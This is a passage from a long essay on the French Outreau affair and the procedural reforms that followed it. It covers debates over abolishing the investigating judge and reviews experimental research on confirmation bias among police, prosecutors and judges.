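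Parliament also changed the rules on group confrontations. A suspect accused by several people can now ask to face each of them separately, and the judge cannot refuse merely because a group hearing has taken place. Cyril Lacombe, Burgaud's successor, had given Sandrine Lavier's lawyer almost exactly that reason. The right is most useful early in an investigation, because separate hearings could not have made Grenon's and Delplanque's accounts independent once they had heard Badaoui's version several times.

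In *Le phénomène Outreau*, Besnier (2008) described the law as an attempt to bring spoken and public argument into the investigation. She thought a heavy inquisitorial legacy stood in its way.

### Expert reports and closing orders

Burgaud had asked the court psychologists whether each suspect had the traits of a sexual abuser, and the defence saw the answers months later. Under the 2007 law, when appointing an expert, the judge must normally send the lawyers the questions for the expert. The lawyers then have ten days to propose changes or ask for a second expert of their choice from the official lists.

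With that right, a defence expert could have challenged the question in 2001, before the psychologist started work. But someone has to make the request, and at Outreau most suspects' lawyers asked for few investigative steps. Houillon had also wanted to give the defence an automatic right to a second opinion once a report was finished, but Parliament generally left the judge free to refuse one.

Lacombe's copied indictment led to another proposed change. Odile Mondineu-Hederer, who had presided over the appeal trial, suggested that the investigating judge should write a summary of the evidence on both sides before the prosecutor took a position. Houillon adopted the idea. The prosecutor would have based his submission on this summary, and the defence could have commented on it.

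Parliament chose a milder rule. The prosecutor still writes before the judge decides, but the parties may reply to the submission. The judge's order must set out the evidence for and against each suspect and give reasons that take account of the parties' arguments. Had this rule applied in 2003, Lacombe would have had to address in his own words any contradiction a lawyer raised, such as the Belgian police note. He could still have copied the rest of the prosecutor's submission. A judge who starts from the prosecutor's draft also starts from the prosecutor's selection of evidence, a problem that Mondineu-Hederer's order of work would have avoided.

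### Detention

The inquiry proposed a two-year limit on pretrial detention for serious crimes, with exceptions for organised crime and repeat offenders. Seven of those acquitted at Outreau had spent more than thirty months in prison, so the limit would have freed each of them at least six months earlier. Houillon also wanted the law to state that judges could not infer a risk of flight from a suspect's denial. Parliament adopted neither proposal.

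The law of 2007 barred judges from detaining someone solely because of media coverage. Judges had detained Franck Lavier and François Mourmand partly for that reason. The law also removed disturbance to public order as a ground for detention in cases of lesser offences, but the ground still applies to serious crimes, the category to which Outreau belonged.

The Ministère de la Justice (2007) told courts in a circular that detention hearings before the investigating chamber would now be public in principle, even if the detainee had not asked for this. The chamber's president can also call a hearing on the whole case once a suspect has been in custody for three months. This power addresses the complaint that the judges in Douai had looked at detention without examining the investigation behind it.

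Houillon had wanted the panel and the investigating chamber to take turns holding such reviews automatically every three months, and he had asked for fifty more judges to carry them out. Parliament instead let the chamber's president decide whether to hold a review. In Douai, that would have been Didier Beauvais, whose court was already overworked and who would have had to choose to add to its caseload.

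Germany was Houillon's model. A higher court there automatically reviews every detention after six months, and he argued from figures for 2003 that the number of detentions drops sharply after that point. The figures are weaker evidence than he thought. Of 34,414 detentions, 15,135 lasted more than three months, and 8,372 of those ended before six months, or 55 percent. That left 6,763, of which 5,257 ended within the next six months. This is 78 percent, but over a period twice as long. The equivalent rate for three months is:

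1 − √(1 − 0.78) ≈ 0.53

Detentions therefore ended at about the same pace before and after the review. The review may still have helped, for instance by making prosecutors work faster in the first six months, but that effect would not appear in these numbers. It also did not prevent a similar disaster in Worms, where courts acquitted twenty-five people of abusing sixteen children in trials that ended in 1997. Some of the accused had spent almost two years in custody.

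The share of detention requests that JLDs approved had already fallen from 92.0 percent in 2001 to 89.7 percent in 2004, before the 2007 law. Vallini put the number of people in prison awaiting a final judgment at 20,000 in 2006. It fell to about 15,000 by 2010 but was above 20,000 again by 2020. Crime and court delays, among other things, also affect that number, but it provides no evidence that the law permanently reduced detention.

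### Centres, second judges and the panels that never sat

When the inquiry reported, 74 courts, in towns such as Abbeville and Guingamp, had only one investigating judge. Together these judges handled just under 5 percent of all investigations. Merging courts was an obvious remedy, but local politicians, court presidents and lawyers often resisted it. Some of these courts had very small bars, such as the one in Lure, which had eight lawyers. Dinan and Saint-Malo, 35 kilometres apart, each had a court.

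The law grouped investigating judges in centres. Since 1 March 2008, only these centres have handled serious crimes and cases assigned to more than one judge. The minister confirmed this in reply to Morel-A-L'Huissier's *Question écrite n° 92204*, a question about delays to the rest of the reform. Grouping alone would not have solved the problem in Boulogne, because the court there already had two investigating judges and both were beginners.

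Courts had been able to appoint a second judge to a difficult case since 1993. But once an investigation had begun, nobody could impose one on the judge in charge, and Burgaud declined a second judge when offered one in 2002. The Sénat noted in its report on the bill that such joint appointments were often hard to arrange. Since the 2007 reform, the investigating chamber has been able to order one without the judge's consent, including at a party's request. This change probably comes closest to what Burgaud's superiors needed, though they would still have had to decide to use it.

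The three-judge panels were meant to go further by requiring shared decisions in every investigation. The panel would have taken the main decisions together and left many other steps to one member. A colleague who attended one of the group confrontations might have objected, but the record could have misled a colleague who only read it, as it did the judges in Douai. The panels would have been most useful if their members had divided the work, for example if one judge had questioned Badaoui while another, who had not read her answers, questioned Delplanque. Neither Houillon's plan nor the law required this.

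Houillon had tried to anticipate the problem of cost, which had contributed to the failure of a similar law of 1985. He proposed one panel for roughly every 500,000 people, and estimated that this would require 110 new judges at 6.4 million euros a year. He remarked that even with the extra judges for the investigating chambers, the plan would cost less than the 12 million euros France had spent sending the aircraft carrier Clemenceau to India and back.

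The panels were due to start on 1 January 2010. Parliament moved the date to 2011, then to 2014, 2015 and finally 1 January 2017. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale that proposed to abolish the panels attributed the delays to a shortage of staff and to a government plan, announced in 2009, to abolish the investigating judge, which made it pointless to recruit for the panels while the plan was pending. Parliament abolished the panels in a law of 18 November 2016, six weeks before they were due to start. One judge can therefore still investigate a serious crime alone, unless someone asks for a second and the court agrees.

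## Proposals to abolish the investigating judge

The law of 2007 kept the investigating judge but was meant to check the office's power through colleagues, recordings and stronger rights for the defence. A more radical proposal, which predated the Outreau case, was to abolish the office, let the prosecutor investigate and keep a judge only to supervise.

### The plan of 1990

In October 1988 the justice minister, Pierre Arpaillange, set up the Commission Justice pénale et droits de l'homme under Mireille Delmas-Marty, with judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers among its members. The commission finished in June 1990, and its reports appeared in 1991 as *La mise en état des affaires pénales*.

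Under their plan, the prosecutor would lead every investigation, including the great majority that never reached an investigating judge. The prosecutor would tell suspects what they were accused of, question them after summoning their lawyers, and hear the witnesses. A separate judge would decide on any measure that affected a person's liberty or privacy, including extending police custody, ordering pretrial detention, issuing arrest warrants, and authorising searches and phone taps.

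The same judge would settle disputes. If the prosecutor refused a step the defence wanted, the defence could go to the judge. The judge would also rule on procedural defects and extensions of time, and would decide at the end whether to send the case to trial. If a prosecutor let a case stall or obstructed it, the judge could ask the appeal court to take it away from that office. The commission thought the job needed someone of at least vice-president's rank, which only 112 of the country's 568 investigating judges then held.

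The proposal caused an outcry among judges, academics and journalists. Investigating judges were looking into the affairs of the governing Socialist Party at the time, so a plan to hand their work to prosecutors under a Socialist minister looked self-interested. Parliament adopted only parts of it, in the laws of 1993 and 2000.

### Sarkozy and the Léger committee

President Nicolas Sarkozy revived the idea of abolishing the investigating judge in a speech at the Cour de cassation on 7 January 2009. A committee under Philippe Léger, a former advocate general at the European Communities' court, had been working on a reform of criminal procedure since October 2008. It recommended abolition in an interim report in March 2009 and again in September. In a question published by the Assemblée nationale, a deputy complained that the president had announced the committee's conclusion before the committee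 did.

*La suppression des juges d'instruction*, Asselineau's critical summary of the final report, describes a "judge of the inquiry and liberties" who would authorise phone taps and most searches. At the prosecutor's request, this judge could also issue arrest warrants and extend police custody. The parties could ask the judge to rule if the prosecutor refused an investigative step, and could challenge the legality of the prosecutor's acts before a new chamber.

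| | Law in 2001 (serious crimes) | Plan of 1990 | Léger plan, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who investigates | Investigating judge | Prosecutor | Prosecutor |
| Who authorises phone taps | Investigating judge | Separate judge | Separate judge |
| Who rules if the investigator refuses a step | Investigating chamber, on appeal | Separate judge | Separate judge |
| Minister's orders to prosecutors in a single case | Allowed in writing | Prosecutor may refuse them | No change |

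### Three reasons for abolition

The commission argued mainly that nobody can both investigate a case and judge disputes about it. An investigator has to form hypotheses about who is guilty, while a judge has to be neutral and look neutral. The two jobs were also too much work for one person. Some judges left the investigating to the police, and some held detention hearings that were little more than a pretence. A judge with both powers might even use detention to put pressure on a suspect.

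Most investigating judges told the commission that the same person should hold investigative and judicial powers. Many of those it consulted feared that an investigator without judicial powers would become a "super-policeman". Giving investigations to prosecutors raises a more serious problem, because a prosecutor also needs a theory of the case. Léger's committee wanted prosecutors to investigate "à charge et à décharge" (for and against the suspect), so one person would still have to build a theory and try to disprove it, and the same office would then argue for a conviction in court.

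The commission recognised this conflict, but replied that a complete separation would put either the police alone in charge of investigations, or the prosecution and the defence jointly, and that neither fitted the French tradition. That may be a good reason to accept the conflict, but it does not remove it. The argument is a much stronger case for taking particular decisions away from the investigator. Parliament did this for detention decisions in 2000, but in 2001 Burgaud still ruled first on every request to test his own investigation.

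Supporters of abolition also pointed out that investigating judges handled few cases. Their share of prosecuted cases fell from about 20 percent in 1960 to under 10 percent in 1988 and around 4 percent by 2010. Léger's committee called the procedure out of date and noted that it had almost no equivalent left in Europe. But the remaining cases include every case bound for the assize court, and much of the decline happened because parliament made it easier for prosecutors to send other cases straight to trial.

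The commission made a better argument from the same figures. In cases without an investigating judge, a suspect could be summoned to court after a long police inquiry without ever having had the right to see the file or make requests. A single procedure would have given all these suspects a defence, but Parliament could also have extended those rights to them while keeping the investigating judge.

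The third reason is that defence lawyers are in an awkward position when they think an investigating judge has missed something. The judge is already supposed to be looking for evidence in their client's favour, so asking for more suggests that the judge has failed. A prosecutor is openly the other side, and the lawyer can argue against the prosecutor in front of somebody else.

To do that well, the lawyer needs time and money. According to figures the commission quoted from the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, France spent no more than 7 francs per inhabitant on legal aid, while West Germany spent 30 and England and Wales 98. In criminal cases alone, the English figure was about fifty times the French one. Part of the gap reflected the larger role of English defence lawyers, but the commission still made legal aid reform a condition of its plan, warning that poor defendants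 would otherwise get only a minimal service. In 2009 a deputy raised much the same objection to Léger's plan in a question published by the Assemblée nationale, saying that only the wealthy could match the prosecutor.

Even a well-paid defence lawyer could not have investigated. The commission had suggested letting the defence hire private investigators, but dropped the idea after almost everyone it consulted rejected it, fearing abuse and greater inequality. The defence would therefore have gained a clear opponent, the prosecutor, and a more accessible judge to appeal to, but it would still have had to ask the prosecutor to look for evidence. Asselineau added that suspects would lose the investigating judge, the only official who had to look for evidence at public expense without also having to prosecute them.

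### Prosecutors and the minister

An investigating judge takes no orders from the government, whereas French prosecutors work under the authority of the justice minister. Putting prosecutors in charge of investigations could therefore let a minister steer or suppress an inquiry into political allies, an objection that was hard to answer under either plan.

The commission did not want prosecutors to be fully independent, because it thought someone with democratic legitimacy had to set priorities, for instance on whether to prosecute strikers for minor offences after the two sides had settled. It proposed instead that the minister publish all general instructions, that prosecutors be allowed to refuse orders about a particular case, and that an independent body check disciplinary penalties and unrequested transfers.

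Léger's committee saw no need to change prosecutors' status. In a reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the minister said the committee relied on the new judge, stronger rights for suspects and victims, and an end to the secrecy of investigations. Michèle Alliot-Marie, then justice minister, called the suspicion about prosecutors "insulting" to the magistrates concerned, according to *Le troisième pouvoir menacé* in Le Quotidien du Pharmacien.

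In *Garantir l'indépendance du parquet*, a January 2009 interview with *Le Monde*, Delmas-Marty objected to the president adopting only part of her plan. Without independent prosecutors, a stronger defence and a judge with real powers, she said, the reform would only move the investigation from a single independent judge to a large prosecution service that lacked independence. She thought prosecutors had become more subordinate to the justice ministry since the 1990s.

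The European Court of Human Rights had just given her some support. In *Medvedyev v. France* (July 2008), seven of its judges remarked that a French prosecutor is not a "judicial authority" because he lacks independence from the executive. France's Constitutional Council had held the opposite since 1993. *Un séisme judiciaire*, by the law professor Renucci (2009), compared the remark to an earthquake. The Court's Grand Chamber reheard the case and avoided the question in its March 2010 judgment.

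Police arrested France Moulin, a lawyer from Toulouse, in April 2005. An investigating judge extended her custody without seeing her, and she was then taken before a prosecutor. In November 2010, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Moulin v. France* that this violated her right to be brought promptly before a judge or similar officer. French prosecutors could not fill that role because they were not independent of the executive or the parties.

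*Moulin* did not make abolition unlawful, because the ruling concerned who may review an arrest and both plans left decisions on detention to a judge. But it weakened the argument that prosecutors could do the investigating judge's work with the same neutrality. Making prosecutors independent of the justice minister would not have solved this, because they would still be a party to the case.

The government never brought its plan to abolish the investigating judge to a vote. At the Cour de cassation's formal opening session in January 2011, its chief prosecutor called for prosecutors to be more independent (Nadal, 2011). A law of July 2013 then barred the justice minister from giving them orders in individual cases. In 2019 the European Union's Court of Justice found French prosecutors independent enough to issue European arrest warrants, a few months after ruling that German prosecutors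 were not. The objection that French prosecutors lack independence is therefore weaker than it was in 2009, though their careers still depend partly on the minister.

France still has investigating judges in 2026. Since 2021, however, frauds against the European Union's budget have been investigated much as Delmas-Marty wanted. French members of the European Public Prosecutor's Office can do most of what an investigating judge does, but they must ask a liberty and custody judge (JLD) to detain anyone. They take no orders from the French justice minister. These are mostly financial cases built on documents, so they give little evidence of how well the model would work in cases that depend on the statements of frightened witnesses.

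### Germany and Italy

West Germany abolished its investigating judge by a law of December 1974. Prosecutors have led all investigations there since, and the Fondation Robert Schuman credits the change with much faster and more effective inquiries. Speed matters greatly to an innocent person in custody, but it does not protect against tunnel vision. Delmas-Marty wrote that German critics thought the supervising judges had too little power over the prosecution. She also said that German ministers did not give prosecutors orders in practice, although the law did not make prosecutors independent.

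Italy followed in October 1989 and went further. Its constitution already guaranteed prosecutors' independence, so the main French objection did not apply. The new code also made an adversarial trial the main stage of the case, where witnesses were meant to give their evidence afresh. The Constitutional Court soon relaxed this requirement, and from 1992 trial courts could again use many statements that prosecutors had collected beforehand. Parliament responded in 1999 by writing the principle of adversarial evidence into the constitution. A year later it gave defence lawyers an express right to carry out their own investigations, which the French commission had rejected.

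Supervising judges in both France and Germany seem to refuse few requests. Geneviève Giudicelli-Delage told the Outreau inquiry that their counterparts elsewhere in Europe also approve almost everything. High approval rates may partly reflect good requests, as with France's liberty and custody judges (JLDs). But Germany also had the failed Worms prosecutions of the 1990s, almost twenty years after it abolished the investigating judge.

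### Outreau under either plan

Abolishing the investigating judge would have put the prosecutor, Gérald Lesigne, in charge of the Boulogne investigation. He had shared Burgaud's theory from early on, so there is little reason to think he would have doubted Badaoui any sooner. Ministerial pressure, the danger that dominated the 2009 debate, has little relevance to this problem.

A prosecutor's office has more than one person, and this might have helped a little. Lesigne's deputy, Véronique Carré, had opposed one of Burgaud's detention requests. But Lesigne was her superior, and if he had led the investigation himself, she would have been opposing her own office's request.

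The supervising judge could have made a bigger difference. Maurice Marlière disapproved of the group confrontations, but as a JLD he had no say in them. Delmas-Marty herself observed that in Outreau the JLD had stayed outside the file, with no real power to change the course of the investigation. Under either plan, the suspects who asked in vain for separate confrontations could have taken the refusal to a judge like Marlière, who had shown he could be persuaded when he released Christian Godard.

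Either plan would have helped in the Outreau case only if several conditions had held. Marlière had the seniority that the 1990 commission wanted, but he was already overworked, and both plans would have added searches, phone taps and disputes to his workload. A lawyer would also have had to make a request, and most of the suspects' lawyers asked for very little. The request would have had to come before the accusers heard one another, but Thierry Dausque's new lawyer could not make his until months after the group hearing.

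## Experiments on how investigators and judges weigh evidence

French reformers argued over which official should investigate, but both sides assumed that having a theory changes how a person interprets evidence. Psychologists have tested that assumption since at least 1960, first with a number puzzle and later with police officers and judges.

### The 2-4-6 task

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students in London that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule. To discover it, the students wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and he told them whether each set fitted the rule. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident.

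One nineteen-year-old had to discover a rule for sets of three numbers, which was that the numbers were in increasing order. She tried 8 10 12, then 14 16 18, 20 22 24 and 1 3 5, which all fitted, and announced that the rule was to start with any number and add two each time. That was wrong. She tried 2 6 10 and 1 50 99, which also fitted, and announced that the middle number was the average of the other two. That was wrong too, and so were her next two rules, which both required equal steps. She found the correct rule after seventeen minutes, when she tried 1 4 9 and it fitted.

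Her first four tests could not separate her rule from the true one, because both predicted the same reply. In terms of the likelihood ratio:

P("fits" | add two) / P("fits" | any increasing numbers) = 1/1 = 1

The participant who thought the rule was "add two" could have asked at the start about a set such as 1 4 9, which breaks her rule but obeys the true one. The reply "fits" has a probability of 0 under her rule and 1 under the true rule, a ratio of 0/1, so that single answer would have refuted her theory.

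Only six of the 29 students got the rule right at their first announcement. They had tried eight sets on average, and had often chosen sets that broke the rule they had in mind. The 22 whose first announcement was wrong had tried fewer than four on average. After being told they were wrong, three students announced the same rule in different words. None of the students had a career or reputation at stake, so people can make this mistake without having a motive to.

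Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, showed why investigators should not always look for cases outside their theory. Wason had chosen a rule much broader than the ones people think of first, so every set that fitted their guess also fitted his rule. If his rule had been narrower, such as consecutive even numbers, a student who believed the rule was adding two would have found her mistake by trying 1 3 5, which fitted her own theory.

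Klayman and Ha call this a positive test, meaning a check on a case that should have the property in question if the theory is right. When the property is rare and the theory covers about the right number of cases, positive tests are more likely to find an error than checks on other cases. Suppose that ten of a town's 1,000 adults belong to a criminal ring, and that an investigator has a list of ten suspects, six of them guilty. Checking someone on the list has a 4 in 10 chance of finding an innocent suspect, while checking someone who is not on it has a 4 in 990 chance of finding a missed culprit, so the first check is 99 times as likely to show that the list is wrong.

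Burgaud was therefore right to concentrate on the people his accusers had named, but many of his tests were almost certain to support the accusations. When Grenon and Delplanque had just listened to Badaoui, their agreement with her was about as informative as testing 8 10 12 in Wason's number task. Checking Pierre Martel's alibi was also a positive test, but it could expose a mistake, and it did.

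### Interrogators who expect guilt

Questioning may change how a suspect behaves, whereas it cannot change a number rule. Kassin, Goldstein and Savitsky (2003), in *Behavioral Confirmation in the Interrogation Room*, paired 104 American students as interrogators and suspects in a mock theft. Half the suspects were guilty. The researchers led half the interrogators to believe that most suspects were guilty and the other half that most were innocent, which gave thirteen pairs for each combination of guilt and expectation.

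Interrogators who expected guilt chose more questions that presumed it, used more interrogation techniques and pressed harder for a confession. Another 78 students then listened to recordings of the interrogator, the suspect or both. They tended to judge a suspect guilty if the interrogator had expected guilt, and they didn't allow enough for how the questioning affected the suspect's behavior.

According to *The Presumption of Guilt in Suspect Interrogations*, by Lidén, Gräns and Juslin, the interrogators who expected guilt pressed innocent suspects especially hard. The paper also describes a similar 2008 experiment by Hill, Memon and McGeorge, in which questioning that presumed guilt made suspects seem more nervous, more defensive and less plausible, again with a larger effect on the innocent. An interrogator who then treats nervousness as a sign of guilt is using as evidence something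 he partly caused. A colleague who listens to the tape will make the same mistake unless he pays attention to the questions.

Thirteen pairs is a small group. Comparing 26 interrogators with 26 others on a yes-or-no measure near 50 percent leaves a margin of error of about 27 percentage points, and any claim about innocent suspects alone rests on half as many interrogators. The 2008 result makes the finding more believable, but the participants were students with nothing at stake.

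Lidén and colleagues tested 60 Swedish police officers, who each read twelve short cases. The officer decided whether to apprehend the suspect in four cases, a colleague had decided in another four, and a prosecutor had decided in the other four. The officers then prepared questions for the interrogation and rated how much they trusted the suspect's denial or confession. Across this experiment and two companion experiments with students, participants prepared more guilt-presuming questions for suspects who had been apprehended and trusted those suspects less.

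Part of that difference can be explained without bias, because an officer who finds the evidence strong will both apprehend the suspect and doubt the denial. Lidén and colleagues point out that they controlled the decision to apprehend only in the cases where somebody else made it. Those cases are the better test of bias, because officers read the same evidence with and without an arrest. An officer learns from a colleague's arrest only how the colleague judged evidence they have both read.

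In two other experiments, Ivar Fahsing and Karl Ask asked 124 English and Norwegian police officers, and later 166 Norwegian police trainees, to list possible explanations for a person's disappearance. Mentioning a decision to arrest someone did not significantly reduce the number of good explanations they listed. In the first experiment, the arrest took up one sentence of the case file, which Fahsing and Ask thought might have been too little to have an effect.

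### Doubting the evidence that does not fit

Swedish psychologists have also studied how police interpret evidence they already have. In *Motivational sources of confirmation bias in criminal investigations*, Ask and Granhag (2005) gave a homicide case to 50 criminal investigators and 68 students. One version gave the female suspect a motive, and the other mentioned a man who might have committed the crime instead. Students who knew about the man were less inclined to interpret the remaining details as signs of her guilt. The investigators thought the case pointed to her in both versions. They may have overlooked the alternative or judged from experience that it was weak.

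In a second study, published in 2007, Ask and Granhag gave 49 investigators, with ten years' experience on average, the version with the motive. The investigators then read a witness statement that either supported or contradicted the woman's guilt. Those who read the contradicting statement thought the witness had seen less clearly, worried more about a week's delay in reporting, and gave the statement less weight. Their ratings of the witness's honesty and emotional state leaned the same way, but those differences could have been due to chance. Investigators given only twenty minutes for the task showed much the same double standard, but the witness statement changed their minds less than it changed the others'.

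Ask, Rebelius and Granhag (2008) then gave 117 police trainees a case against a man caught near the scene, followed by a DNA result, a photograph or a witness statement that either incriminated or cleared him. Again, the trainees thought the evidence was more reliable when it incriminated him. Some whose witness cleared the suspect wrote that a witness ten metres away could not be trusted to identify anyone, while others whose witness incriminated him wrote that ten metres was close enough.

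It can be rational to trust a witness less for contradicting strong evidence. Suppose that the suspect is 80 percent likely to be guilty, and that half of all witnesses are always right while the other half are guessing. A witness now says that the suspect is innocent. Reliable witnesses would say so 20 percent of the time and guessers 50 percent:

P(reliable | says innocent) = (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.29

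Had the witness said "guilty", the same sum would have given 62 percent. So a careful reader would also rate the two witnesses differently. But the testimony must still lower the probability of guilt. A guilty suspect would get the answer "innocent" from a quarter of witnesses and an innocent one from three quarters:

odds of guilt = 4 × (0.25 / 0.75) ≈ 1.33

The probability of guilt falls from 80 percent to 57 percent. An investigator who dismisses the witness and stays at 80 percent has used the theory to rule out evidence against it. The theory also doesn't affect how well anyone sees at ten metres, so the trainees' reasons on that point are hard to defend.

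The trainees had less room to reinterpret the DNA result than the witness evidence or the photograph. To explain this, Ask, Reinhard and colleagues (2011) proposed in *Elasticity in Evaluations of Criminal Evidence* that evidence against one's theory is uncomfortable, and that people can relieve the discomfort by doubting the evidence or by changing their minds. Testimony is easy to doubt, but DNA is harder to dismiss, so it leaves people mainly with changing their minds. If this is right, Outreau was close to the worst case, because almost the whole file consisted of testimony.

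Tamara Marksteiner and colleagues (2010) found the double standard only among police trainees who began by believing in guilt. Those who began by believing in innocence judged both kinds of evidence alike. Loyalty to a first impression cannot fully explain this difference, and a wish to see the case solved may also play a part.

An American experiment had broadly similar results. Steve Charman and colleagues (2017) gave 89 police officers a homicide case with DNA or eyewitness evidence that incriminated the suspect, cleared him or was neutral. The officers then evaluated four ambiguous items: an alibi, a facial composite, a handwriting sample and an informant's tip. Their initial belief about the suspect's guilt influenced how they interpreted every item except the alibi. By the end, even officers who had started with evidence clearing him thought he was more likely to be guilty than they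 had at first. Ambiguous items should roughly cancel out or leave the odds of guilt unchanged, but here they accumulated against the suspect, as the misspelled names, the shaved beard and the gossip did in the Outreau case.

### The order of the evidence

Wallace (2015), in *The Effect of Confirmation Bias on Criminal Investigative Decision Making*, sent online surveys about fictional sexual-assault cases to 166 American police officers, from recruits to criminal investigators. The officers rated guilt from 0 to 10 as the evidence came in. Those who saw the evidence of innocence first gave lower final ratings than those who saw it later. In Heather Price and Leora Dahl's experiment with students, however, later evidence sometimes had more influence.

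The order of evidence can therefore matter, but nobody can say in general which position favours the suspect. The first item has more influence if it shapes how people read the rest, and the last has more if people remember it best. Rating guilt after every item, as the officers in Wallace's study did, may also change the result, because it makes people commit to a view early.

Wallace found the least bias among investigators with more training and experience, but José Kerstholt and Aletta Eikelboom (2007) found no such benefit from experience. They asked crime analysts to take a fresh look at two realistic cases, and told some of them how the investigating team interpreted the evidence. The analysts who knew the team's view moved towards it, and those with about seven years in the job moved as far as those with seven months. This matters for any reviewer who, like the judges in Douai, receives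 a case with the conclusion attached.

### Choosing what to look for next

In most of these experiments, researchers give participants the evidence, but Rassin, Eerland and Kuijpers (2010), in *Let's find the evidence*, let participants choose some of it. In three studies, participants read a case file and chose further police inquiries, some likely to incriminate the suspect and others likely to clear him. Their initial assessment of guilt guided their choices. They also chose more incriminating inquiries when the crime was more serious and when the evidence in the file was stronger.

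But incriminating inquiries rarely made up more than half of the choices, so people did not generally prefer them. The Swiss students whom Egli Anthonioz and colleagues assigned the role of prosecutor or examining judge showed no such preference either. Both experiments gave participants a printed list that included exculpatory options, so they did not have to think of these themselves, which is much of the difficulty. The Winnipeg police had no such list when they failed to order the 100-dollar test on the twine.

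In Barbara O'Brien's experiments, which also tested remedies, students who named a suspect early later favoured lines of inquiry against that person. Committing to a suspect may do more harm than merely having an opinion about who is guilty.

### Judges who have read the file

The experiments closest to the French system concern judges who have two roles in the same case. In Germany, the presiding judge in a criminal case first reads the prosecution's file and decides whether the case should go to trial. The same judge then questions the witnesses and helps decide the verdict, which by law must rest on the hearing alone.

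In the 1980s the law professor Bernd Schünemann tested whether reading the investigation file affects judges' verdicts. He gave 35 German criminal judges the same hearing, based on a real case and open to either verdict. All 17 judges who had also read the file convicted. Of the 18 who had not, 8 convicted and 10 acquitted.

The groups were small, but the gap is too wide to put down to luck. If the file had made no difference, the chance that all ten acquittals would fall among the eighteen judges without it is:

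C(18,10) / C(35,10) = 43,758 / 183,579,396 ≈ 0.0002

That is about one in 4,200. The seventeen judges did not necessarily reason badly. The file pointed towards guilt, so they had more incriminating evidence than their colleagues, and anyone who took it into account would convict more often. They broke the German rule about the hearing, but that is separate from bias. Schünemann's better evidence of bias is that judges who knew the file took in less of the evidence at the hearing that favoured the defendant.

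He called this perseverance. He also described a second effect, in which judges adopted the prosecutor's view of a case more readily than the defence lawyer's. Some of the Outreau lawyers complained of the same thing. The German judges had only read a file, whereas a French investigating judge also chooses what goes into the file and dictates much of its wording.

After studying police officers, Lidén, Gräns and Juslin tested whether ordering a suspect's detention affects how judges later assess the case. They gave 64 Swedish judges eight cases. In some, the judges decided whether to detain the suspect before trial, and in others they learned what a colleague had decided. The judges then rated the defendant's trustworthiness and the strength of the evidence, and gave a verdict. They were more likely to convict defendants they had detained themselves.

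This finding has the same weakness as the police experiment. A judge who thinks a file is strong will detain the defendant and later convict him, and would have convicted him even without ruling on detention. To isolate the effect of deciding, researchers would have to randomly assign some judges to rule on detention, then compare the verdicts of all those judges, whichever way they ruled, with the verdicts of the judges who did not rule. The finding is still a reason for caution. French law forbids a liberty and custody judge (JLD) to try a person whose detention he has ruled on. But the investigating chamber in Douai spent two years upholding detentions in the Outreau case, and then decided whether the same evidence justified a trial.

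Prosecutors seem to lean more towards guilt once they commit themselves publicly. Lidén, Gräns and Juslin (2019), in *From devil's advocate to crime fighter*, found that Swedish prosecutors could argue against their own case before charging and were reasonably balanced while deciding whether to charge. After charging, they leaned towards confirming guilt. Students given the same task leaned that way about arrested suspects from the start, so professional training may help until suspects are charged. On this evidence, the best time for someone else to examine a case is before the decision to charge.

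### Fifty failed investigations

Short experiments cannot reproduce a year-long murder inquiry. In *Case Deconstruction of Criminal Investigative Failures*, Rossmo and Pollock (2018) traced the causes of failure in real investigations. From 275 possible cases, they chose the 50 with the best information and the widest agreement that the investigation had failed. Of these, 43 were wrongful convictions and 42 came from the United States. Two researchers, at least one of them an experienced investigator of major crimes, went through each case and mapped what had contributed to what.

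The map of causes in the case of Michael Morton, a Texan wrongly convicted of murdering his wife, starts with fear in the suburb and a district attorney who interfered in the sheriff's inquiry. Inexperienced investigators and a wrong estimate of the time of death made things worse. The investigators settled on Morton early, read innocent events as signs of guilt, and failed to pursue important leads.

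The 50 cases had about seven contributing causes each. Confirmation bias appeared in 37 cases, more than any other cause. Tunnel vision appeared in 24, and heavy media attention or a high-profile crime in 23. In a common sequence, a shocking crime and pressure for an arrest led to a hasty judgement, then to bias, and finally to a mistake about the evidence. Several of these steps also occurred in the Vosges and Ontario cases.

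Rossmo and Pollock classed 61 percent of the causes as personal, meaning that another detective could have acted differently. That figure partly reflects their coding rule, under which they counted overlapping personal and organisational errors as personal if the individual could have controlled them.

The more serious limit is that they studied only failures. Confirmation bias in 37 cases out of 50 is 74 percent, but that is the probability of finding bias given a failure. A police chief wants to know the probability of failure given bias, which depends on how common bias is in investigations that turn out well. Suppose that one investigation in a hundred fails, and that researchers would find the same bias in 20 percent of the successful ones:

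odds of failure = (1/99) × (0.74 / 0.20) ≈ 0.037

A biased investigation would then have a 3.6 percent chance of failing, against about 0.3 percent for an unbiased one. But if 74 percent of successful investigations were also biased, the two chances would be equal, and bias would be unrelated to failure. The 50 cases are compatible with either possibility. Rossmo and Pollock acknowledge that researchers rarely study successful investigations and so have "little idea" how often the same facts lead to a successful investigation.

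Hindsight adds to the difficulty, because the researchers already knew that Morton was innocent when they read how the police had treated him. When a detective ignores a weak lead and arrests the right man, colleagues call the same behaviour good judgement.

### When narrowing makes sense

Brent Snook and Richard Cullen defended the police in an essay asking whether tunnel vision had been unfairly condemned. They argued that officers cannot realistically investigate every possible suspect, collect evidence on each and try to disprove the case against them all. People with limited time and information use rules of thumb, such as starting with those close to the victim, and stop when an answer is good enough. This approach, called bounded rationality, presumably leads to the right person in most investigations. Snook and Cullen also complained that nobody had defined tunnel vision precisely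 enough to study it, and Rossmo and Pollock agree.

It can be reasonable to concentrate a search on a strong suspect, like the treasurer in the sports-club example, and a wider search has its own drawbacks. Coralie Dando and Thomas Ormerod (2017) studied 60 decision logs from real British investigations, one of which stalled because a public appeal brought in a flood of false leads. Experienced detectives considered several explanations at the beginning and again near the end, which may be a sensible way to narrow an investigation. Less experienced detectives followed a single explanation throughout.

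Saving time is a poor excuse for a double standard about evidence. The officers in the Swedish experiments had already read the witness statement, and judging it fairly would have taken no longer. Bounded rationality also does little to excuse the Morin detectives' long interview about the kitchen clock, or Burgaud's refusal of a second judge. People can improve a rule of thumb only if they find out when it has failed, which can take many years after a wrongful conviction.

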